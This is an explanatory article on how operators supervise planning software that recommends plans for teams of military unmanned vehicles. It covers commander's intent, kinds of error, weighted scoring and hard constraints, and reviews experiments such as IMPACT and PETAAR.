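# Human oversight of AI planning recommendations in military unmanned-vehicle missions

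## Supervising a team of unmanned vehicles

An unmanned vehicle is an aircraft, ground vehicle or vessel with no crew aboard. Military papers shorten the term to UxV, where the x stands for any domain. Armed forces are building software that lets one person, the operator, direct several such vehicles at once. The software includes a planning aid that works out which vehicle should go where and proposes a plan, which the operator accepts, changes or rejects. Human oversight of these missions consists largely of making that decision and monitoring the results.

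In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an operator at a coastal base supervises a small propeller aircraft, a quadcopter, a patrol boat and a ground vehicle. Radar picks up a fishing boat that has stopped in an inlet where nobody fishes, and the operator asks for a closer look. The planning aid recommends plan A, which sends the propeller aircraft in low for a clear picture and takes four minutes. Plan B sends the quadcopter to hover out of earshot and takes nine. Plan A is much better on arrival time and picture quality. But a minute earlier, the operator read an order from headquarters saying that a boarding party is on its way and the boat's crew must not learn that anyone is watching. The crew would hear the low-flying aircraft. The planning aid has no access to the order and headquarters has not seen the plan, so only the operator can notice the conflict.

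### From a crew per vehicle to one supervisor

*The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, reported in 2011 that several operators still commanded a single vehicle. Point-and-click control had already replaced much of the piloting, since an operator could click on a map and let onboard software steer. Laboratories had also shown that one person could control a network of vehicles, though no force yet worked that way.

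Industry and governments are now trying to put several unmanned vehicles under one operator's control. The defence company Thales has begun flight trials of SwarmMaster, a system meant to let a single operator control cooperating drones, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*. The Israeli manufacturer Aeronautics says it has demonstrated one-person control of several aircraft (Aviation Week, *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations*). In January 2026 the US Department of War opened a competition, under a programme called Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, for software that lets one operator task and manage a mixed fleet across domains. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) describes the department's aims but gives no performance figures. The department promises to publish the results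 when the competition ends.

One person cannot run such a team by hand, because there are too many possible plans to compare and too much to attend to. With ten tasks and four vehicles that can each do any task, there are 4¹⁰ ways to assign the tasks, or about a million. If the order in which each vehicle does its tasks also matters, the number rises to 13!/3!, a little over a billion. The software that Cummings and colleagues built produced a plan for a problem of this size in less than a second, while they say people take minutes or hours to solve such allocation problems. Earlier research they cite found that operators' performance can drop significantly when they are busy more than 70% of the time, and steering four vehicles individually would quickly push an operator past that level.

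In supervisory control, a person sets goals and limits, software turns them into detailed actions and carries them out, and the person watches and steps in when something looks wrong. In one system, the operator marks an area of the map to search, gives the task a priority and a time window, and decides which tasks belong in the plan, while the software decides which vehicle does each task and when. Some decisions, such as the release of a weapon, stay entirely with the person. *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (Draper, Calhoun and colleagues, 2017) describes IMPACT, a US research prototype that follows the same pattern with a dozen simulated vehicles defending a base.

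Cummings and colleagues tested whether a human supervisor improves on the software alone in a simulated mission to find, track and neutralise moving targets with two unarmed aircraft, a boat and an armed aircraft. Thirty-one people each ran three ten-minute missions, in which the software offered a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. For comparison, one person played a perfectly obedient operator, accepting every plan, usually within half a second, and never adding a search task. The analysis covers only the nine participants who examined the new plans at the set intervals. These nine changed about 30% of the plans and found up to 50% more targets than the obedient operator. They also searched up to 30% more ground with the two shorter intervals, but this difference disappeared with 120 seconds between plans. Human involvement did not measurably improve the tracking of known targets or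 the neutralising of hostile ones, which depended on quick calculation or fixed rules.

The 50% is a best case, because the other 22 participants ignored the software's prompts or followed only some of them, and performed worse than the nine. The figure also combines two contributions, since the nine could alter plans and send vehicles to places they chose, while the obedient operator did neither. The experiment is decent evidence that a person can add something to planning software, but weak evidence on how often people catch a wrong plan, because the performance measures were area, targets and workload, not the correctness of each plan.

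The same system illustrates what a planning aid can leave out. It tracked uncertainty about where targets might be, but could not handle uncertainty about a vehicle's health or whether a task would succeed. A simulated command centre sent the operator permission to fire and changes in target priority through a chat window. The operator set priorities, so a change announced in the chat could alter the plan only after the operator acted on it. The order about the boarding party in the inlet would have arrived in much the same way.

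### Recommendations and courses of action

In this setting, a recommendation is a proposed plan that takes effect only when a person accepts it. Military staffs call each candidate plan a course of action, and it specifies which forces do what, where and when. Plans A and B for the inlet are two courses of action, and the planning aid recommends Plan A.

Staffs have long drafted and compared courses of action themselves. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) argues for handing part of that work to software because forces now move faster, see further and fight in more domains, while armies have fewer people to do the planning. This is a designers' argument for a framework that is still conceptual, but it is consistent with the counting above.

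*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, describes software that would help a person plan a resupply run or a troop movement. It would consult maps, weather forecasts and reports on dangerous areas, then offer alternative routes with the advantages and risks of each. A person would have to approve any recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems. The design also requires a justification that the reader can trace to the data behind it, so that a person can accept or refuse the suggestion on their own judgement and under the rules of engagement. That justification would cover the data the software consulted, which in the inlet would not have included the order about the boarding party.

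### Commander's intent

The operator in the inlet has an explicit order to follow. Often no order fits, and the operator has to judge a plan by what the commander is trying to achieve. Armed forces have a standard way to state this, called the commander's intent. The US joint definition, which the U.S. Army's *Operational Terms* reproduces from the joint publication JP 3-0, describes it as a short, clear statement of what the operation is for and what military situation should exist when it ends. According to the definition, intent also supports mission command, gives the staff a focus, and helps subordinate and supporting commanders achieve the desired results "without further orders, even when the operation does not unfold as planned".

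For the inlet, a statement of intent might read: "The purpose of this operation is to find out who is landing goods in the inlet and where the goods go. At the end, our boarding party holds the boat and its crew, and nobody ashore has had any warning." The statement doesn't mention aircraft, altitude or noise, but a person who reads it can work out that a low pass by a propeller aircraft is a bad idea, even without the separate order.

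Mission command, the approach that commander's intent supports, leaves decisions about execution to subordinates as far as the situation allows. *ADP 6-0* (2019), the U.S. Army's manual on the subject, explains that no plan can cover every possibility and that the people nearest the action often understand it best. Marine Corps doctrine, quoted in the Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent*, similarly states that the purpose of intent is to let subordinates depart from the original plan, in line with their superiors' aims, when something unforeseen happens. An operator who rejects a recommendation because it defeats the purpose of the mission is doing what a subordinate should do under this doctrine. Whether a machine could take the subordinate's place is a separate dispute.

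Armies differ on what an intent statement should contain. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) cites Australian doctrine, which asks for purpose, method and end state, while the US joint wording omits method. Krueger's *Commander's Intent and CCIR* describes a similar disagreement inside the US Army between defenders of the old formula of purpose, method and end state and those who preferred a list of key tasks. The difference affects how easily an operator can check a plan. If the commander has written "observe from out of earshot", the operator can check plan A against that phrase and see the conflict at once. With only a purpose and an end state, the operator has to work out the plan's consequences, perhaps with a new plan arriving every 30 seconds.

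### Three kinds of error

A recommendation can be wrong for different reasons, and a safeguard that works against one of them may do nothing against another.

*Missing outside information.* Outside information is anything relevant to choosing the right plan that the operator knows but the planning aid lacks, such as the order about the boarding party, a fresh intelligence report, or a remark from the commander that was never entered into the software. Running the calculation again will produce plan A again, and checking the arithmetic will not reveal the problem, because the fault is in the inputs. The operator therefore has to compare the plan with the outside information.

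A planning aid can miscalculate or overlook something even when it had, or could have had, the information it needed. For example, the software might hold the wind forecast but ignore it when calculating fuel, so that the propeller aircraft reaches the inlet and cannot get home, or it might plan a route through an area marked as closed on its map. An attentive operator may spot either error on the display, but a better algorithm or a second program that checks the first may also catch it. The operator needs time and a display that shows the relevant facts, but does not need private knowledge.

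Events can overtake a correctly approved plan. Suppose the operator approves plan B, and three minutes later the fishing boat leaves the inlet. The U.S. Army's manual lists similar ordinary causes: an enemy behaves unexpectedly, a route becomes impassable, or a unit uses up supplies faster than anyone foresaw. No check at the moment of approval, however careful, could have caught the problem. Someone has to keep watching after the plan is approved and be able to send the vehicles new instructions.

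The boundaries depend partly on timing and on what information the operator and the software have. If the order about the boarding party arrives a minute before approval, the planning aid lacks outside information, but if it arrives a minute later, events have overtaken the plan. A broken camera on the quadcopter is outside information if the operator heard about it from the maintenance crew, and an oversight if the software received the fault report but did not use it. If nobody knows about the broken camera, neither a person nor a program can catch the problem by reviewing the plan.

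### Four outcomes of a decision

Whatever the cause of the error, the operator's decision has four possible outcomes. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, describes them by combining signal detection theory, the study of how well an observer picks out a real signal from noise, with two terms from Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse means relying on automation too much, and disuse means relying on it too little.

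| | Operator accepts the plan | Operator rejects or changes the plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Plan is right** | Hit | Disuse |
| **Plan is wrong** | Misuse | Correct rejection |

In the inlet, accepting plan A is misuse and switching to plan B is a correct rejection. If there had been no boarding party and no need for secrecy, plan A would have been right. Accepting it would then have been a hit, and insisting on the quadcopter would have been disuse and would have lost five minutes. Chen and colleagues add a case that the four cells do not distinguish, in which the operator rightly distrusts the plan but replaces it with another wrong one, for instance by sending the patrol boat into the inlet in full view of the crew. They class this simply as an error.

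The total number of right decisions can be misleading. If a planning aid is right nine times in ten, an operator who accepts everything will decide correctly 90% of the time but catch none of the aid's mistakes. The obedient operator in the experiment by Cummings and colleagues did this, and so could score only hits and misuses. Researchers who have counts for all four cells usually calculate sensitivity, which measures how well an operator tells right advice from wrong, and bias, which measures the operator's general readiness to agree.

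Using the table also requires knowing which plan was right. Researchers can settle that before an experiment, but on a real mission it may become clear only afterwards, or never, because nobody sees what the rejected plan would have done. The table also records a decision at one moment, so it suits cases of missing information or miscalculation better than cases where changing events make a plan outdated. Approving plan B was a hit while the fishing boat was in the inlet, but once the boat has left, the operator has to decide again, possibly without a new recommendation on the screen as a prompt.

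## How planning software arrives at a recommendation

Planning software makes a recommendation in response to a request, and the request limits what the software calculates. The US Air Force Research Laboratory led the development of IMPACT, a prototype control station in which the operator makes the request by calling a play. A play is a named, prepared task for one or more vehicles, such as watching a stretch of road or filming a building from all four sides. The operator picks the play and the place, and the software works out whatever the operator hasn't specified.

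### From a play to a plan

If the commander of the simulated base reports an unidentified boat in the chat window, the operator can right-click the spot on the map to open a menu of only the plays that suit that location. The operator can instead click an icon on a separate panel or give a spoken command such as "air surveillance at the flight line". Any of these is enough to produce a plan. The operator can also set conditions, including the sensor, the priority of the task, the pattern an aircraft flies while it waits and what the plan should optimise. Some conditions give the software information it may lack, such as the current visibility, which can determine which vehicles and sensors are useful.

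The planning aid then compares the vehicles that could do the task on criteria such as time en route, fuel use and environmental conditions, and recommends one. A routing algorithm finds the quickest path that avoids no-fly zones. Draper and colleagues describe allocation, routing and the recommendation of courses of action as separate technologies that IMPACT combines in one station. One part can therefore fail while another works; for example, the right vehicle may get a bad route.

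The proposed route appears on the map as a dashed line, and a panel shows the details of the play. The operator can confirm the plan, or change the vehicle or a condition to get another. After confirmation, the line becomes solid and the vehicles set off. The operator can still edit a play that is under way, build a new one with little help from the software, or steer a vehicle by hand.

The laboratory tested the full version of IMPACT with eight serving and former members of the military, six of whom had flown unmanned aircraft. After a day of training, each ran four one-hour missions with four aircraft, four ground vehicles and four boats. They used IMPACT and its 25 plays in two missions, and a station representing the state of the art, without plays, in the other two. With IMPACT, they performed better on several measures and needed significantly fewer mouse clicks to carry out a task.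 They also rated it more usable. Draper and colleagues conclude that the approach supports effective management of a dozen simulated vehicles. The experiment compared two ways of giving orders, so it is better evidence that plays are convenient than that operators can notice a poor recommendation.

The eight operators called 388 plays, nearly all with the mouse and only three by voice. The two operators who used voice did not confirm their plays straight away. They left the panel open, went on to other plays and came back later. The spoken plays took about 14 minutes on average to complete. A confirmation step keeps the software from acting alone, but a busy operator can forget to confirm, leaving a good plan waiting to be carried out.

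### Scores, weights and hard constraints

When several vehicles could do a task, the planning aid needs a rule for ranking them. A common rule adds up predicted costs, each multiplied by a weight:

S = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ = Σ wᵢcᵢ

Here cᵢ is the predicted cost of a plan on one criterion, such as time, and wᵢ is the weight given to that criterion. Minutes and litres cannot be added directly, so designers first convert each cost to a common scale, such as 0 (best) to 1 (worst). The plan with the lowest S ranks first. Some systems add up rewards instead, and the plan with the highest total ranks first.

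In this invented example, an operator wants to look at a jetty and could send either an aircraft or a patrol boat. Lower values are better on every measure.

| | Time (weight 0.5) | Chance of detection (weight 0.3) | Fuel (weight 0.2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aircraft** | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.10 + 0.24 + 0.10 = 0.44 |
| **Boat** | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.30 + 0.09 + 0.08 = 0.47 |

The planning aid recommends the aircraft. It is worse than the boat on detection and fuel, and wins only because it is fast and time carries half the weight. The margin is thin, and moving only about 0.033 of the weight from time to detection would produce a tie. If the designer had given time and detection 0.4 each, the aircraft would score 0.50 and the boat 0.44, and the aid would recommend the boat. An operator who sees only "aircraft recommended" on the screen cannot tell that the choice was close or that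 it depended on the weights.

Weights set the rate at which a plan can trade one cost against another. With the weights in the table, saving 0.06 in time cost makes up for an extra 0.1 in detection cost. A hard constraint allows no such trade, because the planning aid removes any plan that breaks it before ranking the rest. If the operator caps the chance of detection at 0.5, the planning aid rules out the aircraft, however fast it flies, and recommends the boat, whose score is still 0.47. In the inlet mission, the order that the crew must not learn of the surveillance is a hard constraint. If the operator entered it as a somewhat larger weight on detection instead, the planning aid might still recommend the low-flying aircraft.

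If a set of constraints is too strict, no plan can satisfy it. In the system that Cummings and colleagues built, each vehicle had to return to base before its fuel ran out, and no gain elsewhere could override that. The operator could request an extra task by dragging it into a triangle on the screen. If the software could not fit the task in because of time, fuel or a conflict with higher priorities, the task popped back out of the triangle.

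Showing the operator only the top-ranked course of action is a poor choice. Behymer, Ruff and colleagues (2019) gave participants a series of tasks, each with eight courses of action that differed in points, time, fuel and chance of detection. Participants who saw only the course of action with the most points did significantly worse than those who saw four or all eight.

In a follow-up on an improved version of the testbed, twelve employees of a US Air Force base worked with two planning aids, one of which did not account for detection. With that aid, they scored lower when the screen showed one course of action than when it showed four. Participants could always see the figures for all eight courses of action by hovering over them with the mouse, but with the single display they had to look for this information themselves, and they took longer to decide. Across both aids, their choice matched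 the recommendation only about 35% of the time. Several participants thought the software gave fuel too much weight, and many wanted to know more about how it reached its recommendations, such as the weights it used.

### A correct score for the wrong question

Engineers call planning software brittle when it works well on the problem its designers foresaw but fails on a slightly different one. Cummings and colleagues say this happens because an optimisation algorithm can use only measurable variables that its designers identified as critical.

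To continue the invented example, suppose the operator knows that a supply convoy will need the aircraft as an escort in twenty minutes. The score has no term for what the aircraft would miss elsewhere. The software correctly identifies the vehicle with the lowest weighted total for inspecting the jetty, but the operator needs to know which vehicle the base can spare. Adjusting the three weights does not add the missing term. The operator could reduce the weight on time until the boat wins, but that would produce the right recommendation without accounting for the convoy, and it may spoil the next recommendation if nobody restores the old setting.

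A formula can also leave out the possibility that the plan will go wrong. *Planning for Mission Efficiency, Robustness, and Resilience for Unmanned Autonomous Systems* (Gaiewski, Vecherin and colleagues, 2026) finds that route planning for unmanned aircraft considers efficiency but rarely robustness, the capacity to withstand a disruption, or resilience, the ability to recover from one. Its method lets aircraft share some waypoints and adapts the mission as it unfolds, which can raise the probability of covering the whole area despite threats. A second visit to a waypoint is useful only if the first aircraft never arrives, so a formula that counts only distance and fuel scores it as waste.

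Planning software can also recommend changes too often. Cummings and colleagues point out that an algorithm ranks one plan above another even if it is only 1% better, whereas people are often content with a plan that is good enough. Designers therefore have to choose how large an improvement justifies interrupting the operator, just as they choose the weights. Their system flagged a new plan when its predicted performance was 10% higher than the current plan's, and a later version used a threshold of 5%.

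### Letting operators steer the calculation

Around 2011, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested two remedies for brittleness. Operators in one study could add tasks and alter proposed plans, and those in the other could also change the software's objectives.

Both studies used a decentralised planning aid. Each vehicle carried its own planning module, and the vehicles divided the tasks by auction instead of having a single computer assign them. Each vehicle selected the set of tasks that would earn it the highest reward, and its bid for each task was the amount the task would add to the score of its own schedule. Neighbouring vehicles then compared bids, and the highest bidder took the task. These two steps repeated until no conflicts remained. This let vehicles swap tasks quickly and continue with a plan after losing the link to the ground station. The operator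 decided which tasks should go into the auction.

The software planned searches only four waypoints ahead because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length and it had to recalculate every second. A person looking at the whole map could spot a distant unsearched area and create a task there, which forced the vehicles to reallocate their work. This helps explain why the nine participants who worked with the software as instructed found up to 50% more targets. Their advantage over the fully obedient operator stayed above 20% however often new plans arrived.

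At the shorter intervals between plans, part of the smaller gain in area searched may have come from the software replanning too often rather than from human skill. The vehicles searched only when their other tasks left them time, and longer intervals left them more. The software alone therefore covered more ground as the interval grew, and at 120 seconds it covered as much as it did with human help.

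People added little to tracking and neutralising targets, tasks that left them little to improve. The software kept track of known targets between 79% and 99% of the time. It also positioned the armed aircraft by a simple rule, shadowing a hostile target until the order to fire arrived, so the operator only had to make the decision to fire. The operators were busy for only 44% of the mission on average. However, these nine operators were an unusual group, as they played more video games than average and had no military experience. The participants with military experience held negative attitudes towards unmanned vehicles.

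In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues let operators adjust the objective function, the formula by which software scores plans. They argue that play calling has worked in experiments but may be too limiting for complex and uncertain missions, because operators can choose only among prepared plays and cannot tell the software directly what matters. Their formula covered five quantities: area searched, search tasks the operator had created, tracking of targets, destruction of hostile targets, and fuel efficiency. Selecting a quantity gave it a weight of 1.0, and deselecting it reduced the weight to 0.05. For the destruction of hostile targets, deselecting reduced the weight to 0, so that the software would not plan an attack the operator had not asked for.

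The thirty participants, only one of whom had served in the military, worked in three groups. One group had a fixed formula, another could select one quantity at a time, and the third could select any combination. Each person ran two twenty-minute missions. In one, the rules of engagement, which set participants' priorities and when they could fire, changed every five minutes.

The groups did not differ significantly in overall mission performance, measured by area searched, targets found and tracked, and hostile targets destroyed. Operators who could combine quantities reclassified unidentified targets more accurately than those with the fixed formula, which suggests a better grasp of the situation, and they rated their own performance and confidence highest. They also did better than the fixed-formula group at answering factual questions by chat, but the difference fell just short of statistical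 significance. Operators restricted to one quantity at a time had to change the formula 28 times per mission on average, compared with 12 for those who could combine quantities. The single-quantity operators did find more targets in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when the rules put searching first and a formula with a single goal suited the task.

In the most worrying result, three people in the single-quantity group destroyed hostile targets during the first ten minutes of the changing mission, when the rules forbade it. They were the only participants to break the rules. Clare and colleagues could not tell whether inexperience, poor training or the design was the cause. But the design did allow the violations, because the rules arrived as chat messages and the software had no matching constraint. A weight of zero removes the reward for an attack without prohibiting one,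 and selecting the quantity restores the reward immediately. Every launch also required the operator's approval, so these three operators had approved the launches that broke the rules.

Whether control over the weights improves plans depends on who defines "better". Clare and colleagues review an earlier experiment in which six people planned missions for several unmanned aircraft and were told to maximise the value of the targets and minimise time. By those two measures, the best plans came from an interface that did not let people change the formula. Yet the participants preferred the interface that gave them the most control, and said afterwards that they had also weighed risk and other factors by their own standards. A commander who cared about losing aircraft might therefore have ranked the plans differently.

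Adjustable weights help when the formula contains the right quantities but weights them wrongly. They help much less with the aircraft that has to escort a convoy, because the designers chose all five quantities in advance and nobody could add a sixth. One participant who could combine quantities freely still complained, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things."

### Designs from 2025 and 2026

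Newer designs use more information than a play and a location. *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026), from the German Aerospace Center, presents a cockpit display for a fighter pilot who directs several unmanned aircraft with the help of planning software. *Human System Integration in Future AI-Supported MUM-T Mission Management* (Thomas-Friedrich, Ernst and Friedrich, 2026) describes the wider manned-unmanned teaming (MUM-T) system around that cockpit. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* describes software that would plan ground operations for whole units.

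| Design | Input | Basis for comparing plans | Where a person can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPACT | A play, a place and any conditions the operator sets; no-fly zones | Time en route, fuel use, environmental conditions | Calling the play, setting conditions, confirming or editing the plan, steering by hand |
| German cockpit design | The order that assigns the air mission, constraints from higher levels, live measures of progress and risk | Compliance with mission objectives, and risk | Setting priorities, choosing between plans, editing a plan, adding a no-fly zone |
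| Course-of-action generator | Written orders, surveillance reports and images, maps, weather, enemy doctrine | Probability of success, expected losses and reliability in a simulated battle | Judging the options and making the final decision |

In the German design, the planning aid also determines when to propose new plans. It tracks indicators such as risk and available resources, and generates several new plans when one of these indicators leaves its preset bounds. In an example from Ernst and colleagues, a surface-to-air missile system unexpectedly appears near the runway during a strike on an airfield. The current plan turns red on the display, and plans A and B appear beside it with the same set of bars and icons. The pilot can compare the two on the map and see when each aircraft would perform each task. The designers consider human judgement most important when no plan is clearly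 best, for instance when one has a better chance of success and the other a better chance of getting the aircraft home.

The display shows an expected success rate at the top, with compliance and risk underneath. In one illustration, 60% compliance and 80% risk give a success rate of 40%. Ernst and colleagues describe the top figure as the sum of the two below it, but 60% and 80% do not add up to 40%. The average of 60% compliance and 20% safety (100 minus 80) is 40%, so the bar may show a weighted score whose weights the pilot cannot see. A pilot who cared more about the aircraft than about the airfield would want different weights.

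German Air Force pilots who reviewed a mock-up in a workshop were broadly pleased with the layout, but they disliked the text-based task schedule and found the display of risk too detailed. Thomas-Friedrich and colleagues report that the pilots wanted to set rules such as keeping half of the unmanned aircraft within a set distance of their own, which is a hard constraint. The pilots also asked for a way to prioritize task allocation over timing, which is a change of weights. The workshop collected opinions and did not measure whether anyone chose better plans with the display.

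The course-of-action generator takes more steps. A language model would read the order from higher headquarters and extract the commander's intent and the stated and implied tasks. Other models would turn images, speech and sensor data into a map of the enemy, with solid lines for observed units and dashed lines for units whose positions the software has inferred from terrain and enemy doctrine. In the paper's example, a battalion has to take a hill and secure a road. The software would generate several ways to do this, simulate each one against the enemy's most likely course of action, and recommend the best. The ranking may not hold if the enemy does something else.

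A mistake near the start of this chain affects every later step. The paper acknowledges that a flawed analysis of the mission makes flawed courses of action much more likely, and says that stage needs the highest precision. It also calls for explanations throughout the system and leaves the final choice to the commander. A staff officer who reads the extracted tasks before the software generates any options has a fair chance of noticing that one is missing. The omission is much harder to spot in a finished list of options, because every option lacks the same task.

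In the aircraft-or-boat example, an operator who disagrees with the weight on detection can ask for a different number. The generator's simulated battle would instead rely on models trained on doctrine, records of past battles and plans that experts had judged best. Its preferences about what makes a good plan would come from that data, and there may be no single number for a commander to question.

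Parts of such a chain already exist as prototypes. Gluck, a cognitive scientist at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, describes software that reads the order assigning air missions, extracts constraints from planning guidance, and generates and validates a mission plan. In early evaluations, the software saved a lot of time, and its output was often, though not always, comparable to that of human planners. If the software validates the plan against the constraints it extracted, it won't detect a violation of a constraint it missed, and only a person who has read the guidance could catch the error.

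## How commander's intent and intelligence reach the plan

A planning aid compares plans by the quantities and limits in its formula, but a commander states intent in a few sentences about purpose. That intent can reach the plan in four ways. The operator can keep it in mind and override any plan that conflicts with it, or enter it as weights, limits and map zones. Software can read a formatted order or a drawn plan, and a language model can translate speech or free text for the planning aid. Intelligence reports can reach the plan in the same four ways. Each way can lose part of the message, and who can notice the loss depends on which one is used.

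### Why intent is hard to compute with

A commander's intent usually combines several aims, as Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues explain in *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication* (2019). For example, a commander may want to take an objective in the shortest time with the least loss of life. The faster plan may lead to more deaths, and the statement of intent doesn't specify how much delay is acceptable to save lives. Staffs therefore develop several options that show the trade-offs.

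Commanders also leave most exceptions to their intent unstated. Barnes and colleagues give the example of telling a robot to put a glass of water down. A person would look for a table, and would not drop the glass or stand it on the floor. In the inlet mission, the commander wants no one ashore to be warned. If the fishing boat began to sink, almost any naval officer would break that secrecy to rescue the crew, although the order includes no such exception.

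People who have trained together can leave such things out because each can guess what the others know and would do. In 2019, Barnes and colleagues considered software poor at this kind of guessing. Today's language models would probably find the table, but they have no access to what a commander and an operator agreed in conversation last week unless someone recorded it.

Intelligence raises a different difficulty. A report that a lookout now watches the jetty changes a fact that the formula already uses, so the software may have a place for it. But the report may arrive late or be wrong.

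### Overriding the plan or changing the formula

In the simplest approach, only the operator knows the commander's intent and adjusts the plan to fit it. Barnes and colleagues describe a planning aid that sends a ground robot to watch a bridge. The robot falls behind schedule just as watching the bridge becomes more urgent. The operator can propose an aircraft instead and have the software work out the consequences, or can increase the importance of timeliness and see what the software recommends.

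If the operator replaces the plan, none of the commander's intent is lost in translating it for the software. But the software has no new information and may propose the same bad plan again. If the operator forgets the order, or hands over to a colleague without mentioning it, probably nobody at the control station will notice that the plan conflicts with it. The commander might notice, but only after seeing the plan.

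When the operator changes the formula to reflect the commander's intent, the planning aid can use that intent in later calculations. In the aircraft-or-boat example, the aid recommended sending the aircraft to look at the jetty, with weights of 0.5 on time, 0.3 on detection and 0.2 on fuel. Suppose the commander wants an undetected approach, and the operator changes the weights to 0.2 on time, 0.7 on detection and 0.1 on fuel.

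Aircraft: (0.2 × 0.2) + (0.7 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.65

Boat: (0.2 × 0.6) + (0.7 × 0.3) + (0.1 × 0.4) = 0.37

The lower score wins, so the advice reverses, although nothing about either vehicle has changed.

The commander asked for an undetected approach, but a weight of 0.7 on detection still lets an option make up for a higher risk of detection with savings in time or fuel. Suppose a quadcopter becomes available with costs of 0.1 for time, 0.45 for detection and 0.2 for fuel. It scores 0.355 and narrowly beats the boat, although the crew are more likely to notice it. A hard limit of 0.5 on detection excludes the aircraft at any weights but allows the quadcopter. A limit of 0.4 would exclude both. The commander gave no number, so the operator has to choose one, and the commander will not see that choice unless the display shows it or the operator reports it.

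Map zones can also express part of the commander's intent. *Natural-Language to Nav2* (Chae, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for warehouse robots that separates prohibitions from preferences. The software divides the map into cells and assigns each a cost. Cells in a keep-out zone get a cost of 254, which the route planner treats as a solid obstacle, while cells in a zone the robot should avoid if possible get a cost of up to 252. A restriction can also expire, as in "avoid Zone A for the next thirty minutes".

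In the same system, an ordinary keep-out zone lasts for one mission unless the operator makes it permanent or gives it a schedule, so an operator who closed the air over the inlet for one task would have to close it again for the next. Keep-out zones affect the planned route but not the robot's moment-to-moment steering, so a robot swerving around an obstacle could enter a forbidden area. An operator watching the map could see this happen if the map still showed the zone. A zone also does not include the reason it was set, so a relief operator may not know whether it is still needed once the boarding party has arrived.

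### When an intelligence report changes a cost

Suppose a report arrives that a lookout with a small radar covers the sea approach to the jetty. If the report is true, the boat's detection cost rises from 0.3 to 0.8, and its score under the new weights rises from 0.37 to 0.72. The aircraft still scores 0.65, so the planning aid recommends it again. With the hard limit of 0.5 in force, neither vehicle qualifies. The operator must then go back to the commander, who can accept more risk, wait, or find another vehicle.

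The report may be unreliable. If the operator gives it a probability p of being true, the boat's expected detection cost is 0.3 + 0.5p and its score is 0.37 + 0.35p. The aircraft is the better choice only when p exceeds 0.8, but the boat breaks the hard limit when p exceeds 0.4. At p = 0.6, the weighted score still favours the boat, while the hard limit leaves no plan. An analyst who writes only that the report is "probably" true leaves open which of these results applies.

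Averaging also hides what the operator most needs to know, that the detection cost depends on whether the radar exists. If the probability that it exists is 60%, the expected cost is 0.6, but the actual cost is 0.8 if the radar is there and 0.3 if it isn't. A quick look with another sensor might help more than any adjustment to the formula.

If the report goes only to the operator, the software keeps using 0.3 until the operator enters the new figure. If it goes straight to the software, the recommendation can change before anyone has judged whether the source is reliable. The operator may see the aircraft replace the boat and assume the software has found a faster route. A display that marked the changed figure, with the time and source of the report, would give the operator a reason to question it.

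### Orders and sketches that software can read

Armed forces write many orders in fixed formats, and the software described in the previous section extracts constraints from them. Information that has no field in the format has to go in a free-text remark, which the software may skip. Only someone who has read the original order is likely to notice the omission.

Controlled English is a compromise between fixed fields and ordinary speech. It combines a vocabulary for one field of work with software that analyses the language. Barnes and colleagues cite a laboratory demonstration in which the software, trained through interaction with a military intelligence officer, helped a person analyse intelligence. They warn that the approach may be brittle when something new enters the situation. If the vocabulary has no term for warning people ashore, the software should reject the sentence and prompt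 the user for another. If it skipped the phrase instead, the rest of the order would still produce a plan, but without the warning.

Officers also draw their plans. Aldridge, Errico and colleagues introduce PETAAR (Planning Execution to After-Action Review) in *Integrating Human-Robot Teaming Dynamics into Mission Planning Tools for Transparent Tactics*. The toolset is meant to convert a digital sketch of a course of action directly into a model that robots can execute. Expert programmers currently do this conversion, which can take minutes to hours. Because the sketch uses standard military symbols, soldiers and robots could work from the same drawing, and a commander could check it without learning a programming language.

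Twenty-two cadets, staff and faculty at the US Military Academy took part in a pilot study of PETAAR. Each moved four simulated robots across a field in a wedge formation, stopping at three phase lines, the map lines that armies use to coordinate movement. At each line, they radioed a superior for permission to continue. In one condition, participants placed a separate waypoint for each robot. In the other, they placed one waypoint per line for the whole team, and the robots kept the formation themselves.

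Participants who placed every waypoint scored 9.45 out of 12 on average for keeping the formation, while the self-coordinating team always scored 12, which its software guaranteed. Participants also answered 92.8% of questions about the situation correctly when the robots coordinated themselves, compared with 87.6% when they placed the waypoints. The mission took about four minutes either way, and participants' ratings of workload and usability did not differ significantly.

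Participants in the pilot read the sketch themselves and placed the waypoints by hand, so the pilot did not test automatic conversion. The planning interface and the robots' behaviour changed together, so it is unclear which of them improved awareness. The mission was also a straight line over flat ground, so little of the commander's intent could have been lost. A sketch shows places and sequence well, but an arrow to a jetty does not show that the approach must be secret. The person who drew the sketch is best placed to catch that omission, ideally by seeing the robots' planned routes overlaid on it.

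### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

The US Department of War is paying companies to develop the language route through its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator programme. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the department's office for adopting commercial technology, opened a prize challenge on 13 January 2026 with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The goal is technology that can translate a commander's intent "from voice, text, and haptic input into machine execution" (DIU, 2026). The challenge offers up to $100 million, with several awards expected, and companies had until 25 January to apply.

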